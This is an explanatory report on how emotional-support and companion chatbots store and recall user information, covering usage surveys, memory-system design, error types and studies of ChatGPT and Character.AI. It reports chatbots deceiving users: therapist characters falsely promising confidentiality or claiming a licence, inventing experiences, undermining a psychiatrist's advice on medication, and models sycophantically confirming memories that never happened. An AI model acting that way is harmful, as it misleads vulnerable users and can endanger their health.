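# Memory and personalisation claims in emotional support chatbots

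## Companion and support chatbots and what it means for them to remember

Emotional support chatbots are programs that hold conversations, mostly in writing, with people who want comfort, advice or company. Many of them keep information about a user from one conversation to the next, and companies advertise this as memory or personalisation. When a user returns after a week, the chatbot may bring up her job, her divorce or her dog's name.

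When a chatbot recalls earlier conversations, it may leave out something that mattered, repeat a fact that has since changed, or describe a conversation that never took place. Such mistakes are a nuisance in a shopping assistant, but they are more serious when the user has been talking about a death in the family or thoughts of suicide, and when she has told nobody else.

### The products and how many people confide in them

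Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer a character for an ongoing friendship, romance or role-play. General assistants, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, answer questions and help with work, but people also talk to them about their troubles. Purpose-built support apps, such as Wysa and Therabot, provide psychological support, self-help exercises or symptom tracking. Early versions of Wysa and its competitor Woebot mainly followed decision trees and fixed rules (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*). Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, generates its replies with the same kind of AI as ChatGPT. In its first randomised trial, users' symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders fell.

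These groups reflect how companies sell a product, which is a poor guide to how people use it. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a study of five companion apps, describes AI companionship as the use of chatbots to build simulated relationships, and acknowledges that this includes some use of ChatGPT. It is therefore easier to define companion and support chatbots by use as well as by design, and one ChatGPT account can be both. A companion chatbot is one that a company builds, or a person uses, for an ongoing friendship, romance or similar relationship. A support chatbot is one that a company offers, or a person uses, for emotional or mental health support, whether or not it is a medical product.

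Estimates of how many people use chatbots in these ways differ widely. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that 4% used them for companionship. *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), also from Pew, reports that 20% of adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over.

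British figures are higher, partly because the questions are broader. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 UK adults about companionship, social interaction and emotional support together. A third had used AI for at least one of these in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) found that 20.2% of 2,002 adults had tried an AI companion, nearly a third of those only once or twice. Of the people who used any chatbot at least weekly, 31% used one for personal and emotional support. Their online panel probably over-represents keen users of technology, since 92.7% had used a language model, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC.

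Surveys of young people differ even more. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, published in 2026, reports that 19.2% of American adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, reported a figure of nearly 3% for adolescents in England, with markedly higher use among marginalised and vulnerable young people. Among adults, too, use seems to rise with distress. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, described a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought mental health support from it, including almost half of those in severe distress.

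Some estimates are much higher, including one of about 54% of consumers across ten countries. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* cites that figure but warns that robust epidemiological data do not yet exist. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* attributes the spread in estimates to sampling and differing definitions of support. A reasonable reading is that between a tenth and a third of adults in Britain and the United States have used a chatbot for emotional support at some point, and that a much smaller group does so every week.

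Most people who turn to AI for company or support use general assistants. In Kirk and colleagues' sample, 68% of this group had used a general assistant and 5% a dedicated companion. In *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), 74.9% of 467 American and British adults who talk to AI for social purposes named a general model as their companion, while 19.7% named an app such as Replika or Kindroid. Those relationships had lasted almost 19 months on average, though a few very long ones raised the average. Emotional conversations are still a small share of what people use general assistants for. Bernaerts and colleagues cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection.

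### Language models, context windows and memory systems

Nearly all of these products use a language model, a program that generates text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on statistical patterns in the large body of text its developers trained it on. Chatting with the model does not change it. OpenAI describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless" in its developer documentation. A conversation feels continuous because the app sends the earlier messages again with each new one.

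The app can send the model only a limited amount of text. This limit is called the context window, the amount of text a model can read when it writes a reply, and it is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Application-Layer Dual Memory for Conversational AI* (Jena, Padmanabhan and Arumugam, 2026) lists windows of 400,000 to two million tokens for leading models. Two million tokens is enough for more than a million words. As *DiaLong* (2026), a test of long dialogues, points out, the model cannot use anything outside the window. Models also tend to miss material in the middle of a very long text.

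A larger context window does not let a chatbot remember earlier conversations. Jena and colleagues write that a two-million-token window "provides no memory of yesterday's session". Suppose a user tells a chatbot on Monday that her father has died, and opens a new conversation on Tuesday. Unless the product has stored something from Monday's conversation and includes it in the model's input, the model has no text about her or her father and will answer her as it would a new user.

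A memory system is the software that fills this gap. It selects, stores, updates and retrieves information about a user between conversations. *Agent Memory* (2026) divides the work into a path for writing, a path for searching and a policy for maintenance. Designs vary, but the one that Jena and colleagues built for general conversational assistants is a convenient illustration because they describe every step:

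1. The software cuts each message into overlapping pieces of at most 1,000 characters and converts each piece into a list of 384 numbers that stands for its meaning.
2. When the user writes something new, the software converts that message in the same way and compares it with every stored piece.
3. It takes up to five of the closest matches, ignoring any below a minimum similarity, and pastes them as plain text ahead of the current conversation. As the context window fills up it pastes fewer, and eventually none.
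4. A separate table holds short facts under labels, such as a user's preferred programming language. The model can write to this table and search it.

Retrieval means searching stored text and placing the best matches in the context window. Researchers often borrow terms from psychology for the other parts of a memory system. *AgentMemBench* (2026), for instance, compares the context window to working memory, the record of past events to episodic memory and the distilled facts to semantic memory. The comparison is useful for engineers but can mislead users. If a chatbot in such a system writes "I remember that your father died in March", the sentence is at best based on a note that other software has just retrieved. The chatbot can also write it without any note, because people often say such things in the text used to train models.

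### Why continuity matters in support

In their social penetration theory, set out in 1973, Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor proposed that relationships deepen as people gradually reveal themselves, from safe facts to painful ones. Each disclosure depends on earlier ones. A woman who has said that she was not with her father when he died can go on to say why that troubles her, but if her listener has forgotten the first part, she has to start again.

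A related idea in psychotherapy is the working alliance, the collaborative partnership between therapist and client, which Bernaerts and colleagues call central to support from human professionals. Researchers have since applied the idea to software, using a six-item questionnaire to measure a "digital working alliance" between a person and a program. Participants in the Therabot trial formed such an alliance. Bernaerts and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 349 Belgians who used chatbots for their mental health and found preliminary associations between a stronger alliance and engagement with the chatbot. Because this was a single survey of volunteers, it cannot show whether the alliance led to engagement or the reverse.

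Companion chatbots offer something similar outside treatment. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, journaling or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The review links this relief to "feeling heard", a feeling that memory may strengthen. In the Psychiatric Times commentary *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), Frances and Noorily argue that systems that retain histories and disclosures will seem more relational and deepen emotional dependence.

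The one large experiment on this question gives that view only weak support. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to a model that could read their earlier chats or to one that could not. After four weeks of short weekday conversations, access to earlier chats had made no difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the model, or to their emotional or social health. It did move them about three percentage points towards seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool. But the participants came from the general public, and some of them discussed government policy instead of their own lives. The trial also did not compare accurate memory with inaccurate memory, a difference that matters to a grieving user whose chatbot gets her father's death wrong.

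When a user keeps conversations with a chatbot secret, nobody else can notice if it gives a false account of what the user once said. In the American study of adolescents and young adults, 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one. Of the 42 Belgian students who were in therapy or had been, 35 had not told their therapist about their conversations with chatbots.

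### Four ways for a memory to be wrong

The standard for checking a chatbot's memory is the shared history, meaning what the user and the chatbot actually said to each other in earlier conversations. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her father died of a stroke in March, that she is staying with her sister, and that she has hardly cried. In June, she tells it that she has moved back home.

| Error | Definition | Example |
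|---|---|---|
| Omission | The system fails to store or use something the user did disclose | The chatbot suggests that she ring her father for advice |
| False recall | The chatbot states that someone said something, or that something happened, in the shared history, and this is untrue | The chatbot writes that she told it about the poem she read at his funeral, which she never mentioned |
| Stale memory | A stored fact was once true of the user and no longer is | In August the chatbot asks how she is getting on at her sister's |
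| Over-inference | A claim about the user goes beyond what her own statements support | The chatbot tells her that she is suppressing anger at her father |

False recall includes distortion as well as invention. A chatbot that places the death in May, or blames a heart attack, misstates something the user did disclose. The user can also contribute to the error. If she is sure that she once described the funeral, but never did, the chatbot may agree with her. Agreeing at the expense of accuracy is known as sycophancy. The better response is abstention, which means saying that one does not know or remember when the record contains no answer. If she did describe the funeral and the system failed to keep the description, the chatbot can honestly say "I have no record of that", but abstaining does not correct the omission.

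If she had never mentioned the move, the question about her sister would be just as out of date, but no memory system could have prevented the error. A fair test of updating can therefore count only the changes that users mention.

Over-inference is harder to score than the other errors because nothing in the record contradicts it. A chatbot may infer that a user is angry, and it may be right even though she has not said so. But if it stores that guess as a fact, it can repeat it weeks later as something she said. Preventing this requires provenance, which is a record of who said each thing, when, and whether it was fact, fiction or inference. Provenance would also help the chatbot distinguish a death in a role-play from a death in the user's family.

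### Three claims that can be false

People who complain that a chatbot's memory deceived them may be referring to any of several claims, each of which needs different evidence. When a company advertises that its app remembers conversations or learns about the user over time, checking the claim requires knowing what the app stores, for how long and for which customers, and how reliably it retrieves the right item. When a chatbot writes "I remember you telling me about the funeral", the claim is much narrower, and the log of that user's conversations is enough to check it. The advertisement can be accurate while the chatbot's statement is false, because a working memory system still makes errors. The reverse also happens when a chatbot correctly repeats something from an hour ago in an app that keeps nothing overnight.

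A chatbot's apparent memory also implies that it understands the user, though nobody states this outright. When it correctly mentions a user's father's stroke in a gentle tone, it seems to have followed her story and to care how it goes on. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) connect this impression with the ELIZA effect, named after a 1960s chatbot, which is the habit of reading more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify. They argue that personalisation that resembles memory and fluent, responsive language together intensify the effect by making computation look like care.

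Kirk and colleagues measured part of this impression by asking participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how much the model remembered them. Participants whose model could read their earlier chats gave an average of 83.6, while those whose model could not still gave 33.0. Within this second group, the versions that the researchers had made warmer and more relationship-seeking were rated 13.2 points more personalised than the cooler ones. The warmer versions also joked, simulated emotion and claimed experiences of their own. Kirk and colleagues suggest that such behaviour creates an illusion of personalisation, which may be why real access to earlier chats made so little difference.

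## What companies say their products remember

Companies that give their chatbots a memory usually say it is so that users don't have to explain themselves twice. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, promises conversations that start "from shared context rather than from scratch". Replika's listing in Apple's app store says the chatbot remembers "your people, plans, and goals, so you don't have to repeat yourself". *Memory basics*, from Kin, an app with AI advisors and a journal, tells users that they will "never need to repeat" themselves.

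### The case for memory

OpenAI illustrates the benefit of memory with errands, such as buying camera equipment or finding a hotel with good air conditioning. The argument for memory is stronger for someone in distress. A woman whose father has died may find it hard to tell the story more than once. If the chatbot stores it, she can later write "today was his birthday" without explaining it again. Users can also ask a chatbot to remember to avoid a subject. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to respect preferences such as "don't bring up Stan again" from one chat to the next.

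In *AI isn't the problem, it just forgot real life*, Replika's chief executive, Klochko (2026), makes a more ambitious case for an AI that follows up, knows the people in a user's life and nudges the user to contact them. To show that Replika helps, Klochko quotes two users from studies dated 2020 and 2023. One said they had lost their fear of judgement, and the other said Replika had encouraged them to socialise. Neither quotation concerns memory, and both predate the "rebuilt memory architecture" that Replika launched in 2026.

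There is little independent evidence that memory is useful. Kirk and colleagues found no gain in helpfulness in their trial, although probably few of the participants had a painful history to repeat.

Memory can also lead a chatbot to raise a painful subject that the user would rather leave alone. Harrison Dupré, in *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?*, describes how Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, mentioned his divorce to ChatGPT while planning a summer trip. Del Rosario told the Wall Street Journal that for months afterwards the chatbot steered unrelated conversations back to his marriage.

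### Claims and concessions

A memory claim is measurable if someone could check it against a log of the user's conversations. For example, a tester could mention ten friends to Replika and, a month later, count how many it names correctly. Nobody could test the claim that Replika "understands you" this way, because the company has not defined what would count as failure. Nomi, another companion app, makes both kinds of claim. It advertises strong short-term and long-term memory and says users will feel "truly valued and loved". Digital Trends quotes its slogan, an "AI companion with a memory and a soul".

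Even measurable claims are slow to check. As Nerdbot points out in a promotional article about Nomi, confirming that a companion has remembered a detail for three months takes three months of chatting. Nomi's response is a diagram called Mind Map, which shows users what their companion remembers.

The table compares six products. The Character.AI entry draws on *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report for two American consumer groups. The last two rows come from *Memory Profile*, a help page for the AI journaling tool Mindsera, and from the user guide for JanitorAI, a role-play service.

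| Product | Claim about memory | Is it measurable? | Limits conceded | What users can see or change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Remembers relevant preferences and details from past chats | Yes | OpenAI admits that stored memories go stale and can become incorrect | An editable summary, saved memories and some of the sources behind a reply |
| Replika | Remembers people, plans and goals, and "understands you" | Only the first part | It will "usually" remember interests, friends and family | Entries in a Memory tab, which users can add or remove |
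| Character.AI | "Better memory" for paying subscribers | Yes, by comparing paid and free accounts | A notice tells users to treat everything a character says as fiction | Hengesbach and Winters found no option to keep chats out of model training |
| Nomi | Strong short-term and long-term memory | Not until the company defines "strong" | The founder says that much about its model must stay secret | The Mind Map |
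| Mindsera | Keeps facts from journal entries and does not infer or assume | Yes | AI systems can make mistakes | The whole profile, which users can edit or delete |
| JanitorAI | Uses notes that the user writes about the character and the story | Yes | Too many notes can make the AI forget or misinterpret | The notes themselves |

Mindsera's claim is unusually specific. It amounts to a promise that the profile contains no inferences that go beyond what the user wrote, and she could disprove it by finding one.

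Replika's help pages are less consistent. Replika uses the word "usually" in *Profile Information*, but on another page it reassures users who change their companion's name that the companion will "still remember everything you've shared and learned together". Replika also describes two layers of memory, one that users can read in the Memory tab and a deeper one that draws on patterns in their whole conversation history. On the same page it says that the system keeps no permanent record of their conversations, which is hard to reconcile with a layer that draws on the whole history. It also advises users to delete memories only when necessary, since deletion may affect recall.

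Some companies also say their chatbots can reach any past message, which does not mean they will pick the right one. When OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "can now reference all your past conversations!" *Long term memory for your companions + Edit images* (2026), from the companion app Nastia, says that companions are "fully able to retrieve messages from any past moment". OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, explains that ChatGPT does not keep every detail and does not search a user's history for every response.

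Some companies reserve their best memory features for paying customers. Nastia offered its new retrieval feature to paying members, and Character.AI includes better memory in its subscription. Replika promises improved memory in a paid mode, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's education website. Users with free accounts may therefore have weaker memory features than the ones they have read about.

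### Published accuracy figures

OpenAI has published figures for ChatGPT's memory, while the other five companies attach no accuracy figure to the claims in the table. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the results for the 2025 and 2026 systems:

| What OpenAI tested | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
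| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These are large improvements, but the 2026 system still failed about a sixth of the factual tests and a quarter of the tests that depended on the passage of time. OpenAI describes the factual test as a set of prompts that ChatGPT can answer well only by recalling something about the user. This is useful for detecting omissions but much less useful for measuring false recall, because testers have to ask about things the user never said to find out how often a chatbot invents memories.

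OpenAI illustrates its figures for the passage of time with a memory that a user is going to Singapore in July, which the new system later rewrites to say that the user went to Singapore in July 2026. This is a sensible update if the trip took place, but if the user cancelled it without telling ChatGPT, the system has recorded a trip that never happened. The mistake is trivial for a holiday but could be more serious for a wedding or a baby's due date.

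### Who controls what ChatGPT stores

OpenAI's documentation about memory uses the phrase "You're in control" five times, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026). The article contrasts this promise with a study of what ChatGPT had stored about its users.

For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States. The participants obtained their full chat histories under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and donated them. ChatGPT used a separate tool to write memories, which left traces in the histories. From these traces, the researchers recovered 2,050 memory entries belonging to 65 participants, along with the message that prompted each one.

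A search of those messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory" found an explicit request in only 84, or 4%. By this count, ChatGPT created the other 96% of entries without one. The true share of requests may be somewhat higher, because a keyword search will miss a user who writes "keep in mind that I'm a widow". OpenAI's documentation discloses that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. The control it offers users comes mainly afterwards, when they review what the system has kept.

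OpenAI makes a stricter promise about sensitive subjects. *Your Year with ChatGPT* says ChatGPT is "trained not to proactively remember sensitive information, such as health details". Dash and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to label the memory entries, and it found health information in those of 35% of participants. Columbia Journalism Review reports that 28% of entries contained sensitive personal data, but that figure covers any personal data under the GDPR, including a name. 7% of entries contained data in the law's specially protected categories, such as health or religion. Both shares are approximate, because the researchers' labels matched the model's only 74% of the time.

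Just over half of the entries (52%) described a user's state of mind. Most of these recorded wishes and goals, but one recorded that the user "has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family". Such an entry may make the next conversation easier for someone who uses ChatGPT for support, but it may also remain after the feeling has passed.

Most entries were faithful to what users had written. GPT-4o classified 77% as repeating or paraphrasing the user and another 14% as following logically from the user's words. It rated 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported, although some of those came from uploaded files that it did not have access to. One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". When another asked it to give somebody a more interesting occupation, apparently for a story, ChatGPT recorded the new job as a fact.

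A larger study had a similar result on user control. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 memory entries from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for user commands in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings, and found that 4.64% of entries followed a command.

The paper reports that 41% of entries disclosed health information, a very broad measure that includes a user's age or occupation when it gives context to a question about health. Within narrower categories, the paper classified 515 entries as concerning a symptom, a particular clinic or doctor, a medical identifier, or a stigmatised condition such as mental illness or drug use. Users had given only about 327 commands to remember something, on any subject. If both counts are right, ChatGPT must have stored at least 188 of these more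 sensitive entries unprompted, contrary to OpenAI's description of its training.

Zaman and Hoque also argue that memory turns passing complaints into permanent traits, and their examples support this. One entry, with its details altered for privacy, describes a user as having a persistent dry cough and a slight evening fever, and it would still describe the user that way after they recovered. But they rated 3.6% of memory entries as high or extreme privacy risks, the same share as in the conversations, so their totals do not show that ChatGPT is more likely to save the riskiest material.

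Users can correct or delete an entry only if they know it exists. OpenAI says that ChatGPT tells users when it saves or updates a memory, but the notice did not always appear when Zaman and Hoque tried this. In *Ghost of the past* (2024), a study of 40 users, 30 did not notice when the system added to its memory and 28 were unaware that it was using memories at all. When asked what would motivate them to manage these memories, 35 mentioned privacy and only 14 mentioned accuracy.

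Both studies of stored entries cover ChatGPT's older list of saved memories. The system that OpenAI announced in June 2026 works in the background and depends even less on explicit requests. It gives users a summary to read and correct, but OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details. ChatGPT also lists sources under a reply, but these may not include everything that shaped it. Users can ask ChatGPT what it remembers, but the answer can contain errors. In an OpenAI forum thread called *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, users objected to losing the itemised list, which one had relied on to configure how ChatGPT behaved.

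The gap in the list of sources matters because memory can influence a chatbot's advice without any mention of past conversations. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Your Chatbot has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* (2026), the centre's chief AI scientist, Josh Joseph, imagines a user who once mentions being stressed about money. Weeks later, the chatbot steers her towards higher-paid jobs instead of ones that might suit her better, and she never learns why.

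Deleting a memory takes more work than reading one. A user who no longer wants ChatGPT to know about her father's death must delete the saved memory and the chat in which she first mentioned it, then check the summary, her other chats, her files and any connected apps. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the death less often but leaves the original text in place. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. In July 2025 tests described in Columbia Journalism Review, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found that chatbots could sometimes resurface memories that a user had deleted.

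OpenAI is more cautious with professional users. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the new memory is off by default. If an administrator makes it available, OpenAI tells users not to enter protected health information while using it. OpenAI does not prohibit this in the public version, but advises people to review their settings and to choose a temporary chat without personalisation if they do not want what they write to be used for memory.

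### What therapist characters told a tester

A company's help pages are of little use if its chatbot contradicts them. *No license required*, by Hengesbach and Winters for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, examined what Character.AI's chatbots told a user about themselves. It covered five of the most popular generic characters that presented themselves as mental health professionals, four therapists and a psychiatrist. One researcher held a single conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each, posing as an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with an antidepressant and with the psychiatrist who had prescribed it.

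The researcher asked all five characters whether they would share what the user told them, and each promised confidentiality. One wrote: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." But Character.AI's terms allow the company to distribute and commercialise what users submit. One character falsely claimed to be licensed. Another wrote "I've been there too" about medication that had not helped, which was an invented experience offered as a reason for trust rather than a case of false recall.

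At first, the characters warned against stopping the medication without a doctor, but later in the conversations two of them supported the plan and set out how to reduce the dose. One suggested first cutting it by a fifth, and replied "Forget the professional advice for a moment" when the user mentioned that the psychiatrist thought the drug was helping.

Hengesbach and Winters's report shows how far a character's assurances can depart from Character.AI's own terms. Their five conversations with one invented user cannot show how often the company's chatbots behave like this, and they do not present them as a comprehensive review. They also did not test recall between conversations. Character.AI displayed a warning that the therapist was not a real person or licensed professional, but the warning vanished once the conversation began. A smaller notice telling users to treat everything as fiction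 stayed below the text box.

That notice applies to a character's memories as much as to its medical advice, yet the conversation encouraged the user to rely on both. The character that proposed the lower doses said of the risks, "we'll watch for them together". To keep that promise, it would have needed to remember what the user was taking and when each reduction began. The user would have had trouble checking its account of those details, because Character.AI's chat screen showed no dates or times beside the messages.

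## How a chatbot comes to misremember or invent shared history

An error in a chatbot's memory often begins weeks before the user reads it. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a test of memory systems, distinguishes four operations: extracting information from a conversation, updating what is already stored, retrieving what seems relevant, and answering. How the software stores each note also matters, because a note can lose its date or source.

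To follow one disclosure through these stages, take an invented user, Hannah, who has three conversations with a support chatbot in March:

1. She writes that her sister Ruth died in January. They had quarrelled at Christmas and had not spoken since.
2. A week later, she asks the chatbot to play Ruth, alive and phoning to make peace. In the scene, Ruth says she has moved to Bristol and invites Hannah to stay.
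3. A few days after that, Hannah corrects herself. Ruth went into hospital in January and died on 2 February.

In May she opens a new conversation with "I've been thinking about Ruth today". A chatbot that used the shared history properly would treat Ruth as dead, give February if it gave a date, and mention Bristol only as part of the scene.

### Extraction and storage

In many memory systems, a language model reads each conversation and writes short notes for later use, such as "Hannah's sister Ruth died in January". Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* describes ChatGPT's memory file as "the system's edited version" of what seems worth carrying forward. If the notes omit Hannah's quarrel with Ruth, the chatbot may suggest in May that she think back to their last Christmas together. To Hannah, it will seem to have forgotten what troubles her most.

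Notes can also contain more than the user meant. Hannah might write of Ruth, who had hidden her illness, "I could have killed her for not telling me". Under the extraction rules in *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, software must not store the literal content of jokes, sarcasm or hyperbole. It also must not treat the chatbot's guess about a user as the user's own statement unless the user clearly confirms it. If the chatbot writes "It sounds as though you feel guilty" and Hannah changes the subject, a system without that second rule could tell her in May, "You told me how guilty you feel."

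A chatbot's mistakes can enter the notes by the same route. In one of Chen and colleagues' illustrations, the chatbot mistakenly says that a user's friends Linda and Mark supported her. The user thanks it and names Linda and Joseph, but the memory system stores Mark, and later replies can draw on that error.

Developers can reduce omissions by having the software store more, but then it also stores more that it should have left out. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the notes that several memory systems took on real conversations with notes that human annotators had approved. EverMemOS captured 93% of the approved memories, but only 5% of its notes matched an approved memory. Mem0 captured 69%, and 45% of its notes matched. Many of the unmatched notes are probably trivial rather than false.

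Some stored notes are false. The blogger Mark Carrigan, in *LLM enshittification mechanism #1*, lists entries that ChatGPT had saved about him, including the false claims that he had a son and was taking a supplement for ADHD. He does not say where the entries came from, but ChatGPT could have misread a joke, a hypothetical or a remark about somebody else.

A chatbot's note about a user is hard to check later if the software stores only the text. A year on, an undated note reading "Ruth died in January" does not show which January is meant, or whether Hannah wrote it or the chatbot inferred it. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, an account of ChatGPT's memory in 2025, reproduces a profile in which summaries of the user's behaviour are labelled "Confidence = high". Such a rating cannot replace a reference to the messages behind an entry, because a wrong inference can be rated as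 highly as a quotation.

### Updating and retrieval

When Hannah corrects the date, the software has to find the old note, recognise the conflict and change the right part. In the system that Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) built for *MemGuard*, a language model compares each new item with up to 20 similar notes and then adds it, revises an existing note or skips it. Any of the three can be the wrong choice. Adding the correction without removing the old note leaves two dates for Ruth's death. If the model skips the correction as a duplicate, the wrong date, January, stays in the note. A bad revision could replace the note about the death with "Ruth went into hospital in January", and the chatbot might then ask how Ruth is recovering.

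The wording of the reply also affects its accuracy. "You told me that Ruth died in January" accurately reports the first conversation, though it omits the correction, while "Ruth died in January" is false. January was never the right month, so the error is not a memory that was once true and went out of date. Hannah would probably take either sentence as proof that the chatbot had not listened.

A correction may also change only one of several stored copies. OpenAI says ChatGPT can draw on both past chats and saved memories. In a product that does this, a saved memory may have the right date while the chat where Hannah first gave the date still has the old one.

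Retrieval raises a different problem, because similarity of topic is a poor guide to what a user needs. The role-play might run to forty messages, nearly all about Ruth, while the correction is a single message. A search for text resembling "I've been thinking about Ruth today" may return several messages from the role-play and miss the correction.

Ha and colleagues studied where errors begin using LoCoMo, a set of long, machine-written conversations with questions about their content. They traced each wrong answer to the earliest stage that had failed. When the conversation contained the answer, 63.8% of the errors began at retrieval, meaning the software had stored the evidence but then missed it or ranked it too low.

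Many systems also retrieve memories when none are relevant. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems with questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed. The systems still retrieved many entries, most only weakly similar to the question, which the model may then fail to ignore.

Carrigan had this trouble while working on a book draft with ChatGPT, which kept discussing a different book. He thought this was "the most widespread hallucination I've seen in years" until he realised that he had discussed the other book with ChatGPT a month earlier. If he is right, the error was hard to recognise because each detail was true of something he had written. Something similar could happen to Hannah if she had once described a friend's funeral to the chatbot and it attributed details of that funeral to Ruth's.

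### Writing a reply without a record

Even when retrieval works, the model can misuse what it receives. It can also invent a memory when it receives nothing relevant. Suppose Hannah never told the chatbot about Ruth's funeral, but asks in May, "Do you remember what I told you about the funeral?" The model might reply, "Of course. You said it rained, and that you read out one of her letters."

A chatbot can invent a shared memory because it generates replies the same way whether or not it has a record of the event. It produces a likely continuation, and people asked "do you remember" by a grieving friend usually say yes and add a detail. Hannah's question mentions the funeral, and the model can add rain and a reading because they are typical of funerals. Unless the developer has added a separate check, nothing compares the reply with the log of past conversations. Developers can train or instruct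 a model to abstain, but its strong tendency to accept the question's premise works against this.

Hu and colleagues tested models with 200 questions built on plausible but false memories. They first gave the questions to models with no memory system, and a language model scored each reply from 0 (full acceptance of the false memory) to 100 (complete resistance). GPT-4o-mini averaged 68, but Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 26 and two Qwen models averaged 34 and 37. Adding a memory system lowered every score. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the newest products, but they show that a model can confirm something that never happened even without faulty stored notes.

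Chatbots do not always respond the same way when a user mentions an earlier conversation. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a user who asked whether the model remembered their last conversation. The model indicated that it could not, and the user moved on. Another user explained that a laptop had died during an earlier conversation about physics, and the model replied, "Would you like to continue our conversation?" This reply invented no details, but it accepted the user's account of a conversation the model had no access to.

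The child-safety benchmark *CAREBench* (2026) contains a similar contrast between more recent models. A user mourns a fantasy story she built with the chatbot and the warmth of the chatbot's earlier replies. In a sample reply, Claude Fable 5 writes that it has no memories of their past conversations and invites her to describe the story's world. GPT-5.4 offers to "try to find that voice again" and does not mention that it may have no access to the story. Claude's answer is the better abstention, provided it is true. In a product with a memory system, a model that has received no notes might wrongly say that none exist.

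Apart from false recall, models also invent pasts for themselves. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) reports that when users shared a real experience and invited the model to respond in kind, a model made up personal history on about 40% of turns, such as having volunteered on a crisis line. Telling the model it had no past reduced this to 1%. The size of the drop suggests that developers can prevent much of this kind of invention.

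Chatbots may invent only some of their baseless answers while writing the reply. Ha and colleagues analysed errors in which a system answered a question even though the conversation didn't contain the answer, and found that 97.7% of them began when the software wrote its notes. The notes already contained something unsupported or too general, which made the question look answerable. Their method somewhat favours this result because it assigns each error to the earliest stage that failed, so it attributes the error to a bad note even if the model would have invented an answer without it. They also studied systems that had plenty of notes, whereas Hannah's chatbot might have none about the funeral.

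Hannah would see the same fluent sentence whatever the cause. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* warns that Claude "can write things that might look correct but are very mistaken". Memories are harder to check than general knowledge, since no encyclopedia records what Hannah said in March. Specific details make the problem worse, because a friend who mentions the rain usually remembers the day, but a model can easily make up such a detail.

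Asking the chatbot to explain its mistake does not establish the cause either. When Carrigan asked GPT-5.2 why it had discussed the wrong book, it gave an articulate explanation of how its retrieval had weighted older conversations. That explanation may be correct, but the model wrote it after reading Carrigan's own diagnosis, and nothing indicates that it could inspect the retrieval step it described.

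### How role-play becomes fact

Hannah's scene with Ruth is particularly risky because she marks it as fiction only once. She writes "let's pretend she's alive" at the start, and the next forty messages read like an ordinary phone call. A model summarising them may write a note that "Ruth has moved to Bristol and has invited Hannah to stay", which matches the conversation but omits that it was pretend. Because this note is newer than the one about Ruth's death, an updating step that favours recent information could replace the true note with the fictional one. In May, the chatbot might then ask, "Have you decided when you're going to see Ruth?"

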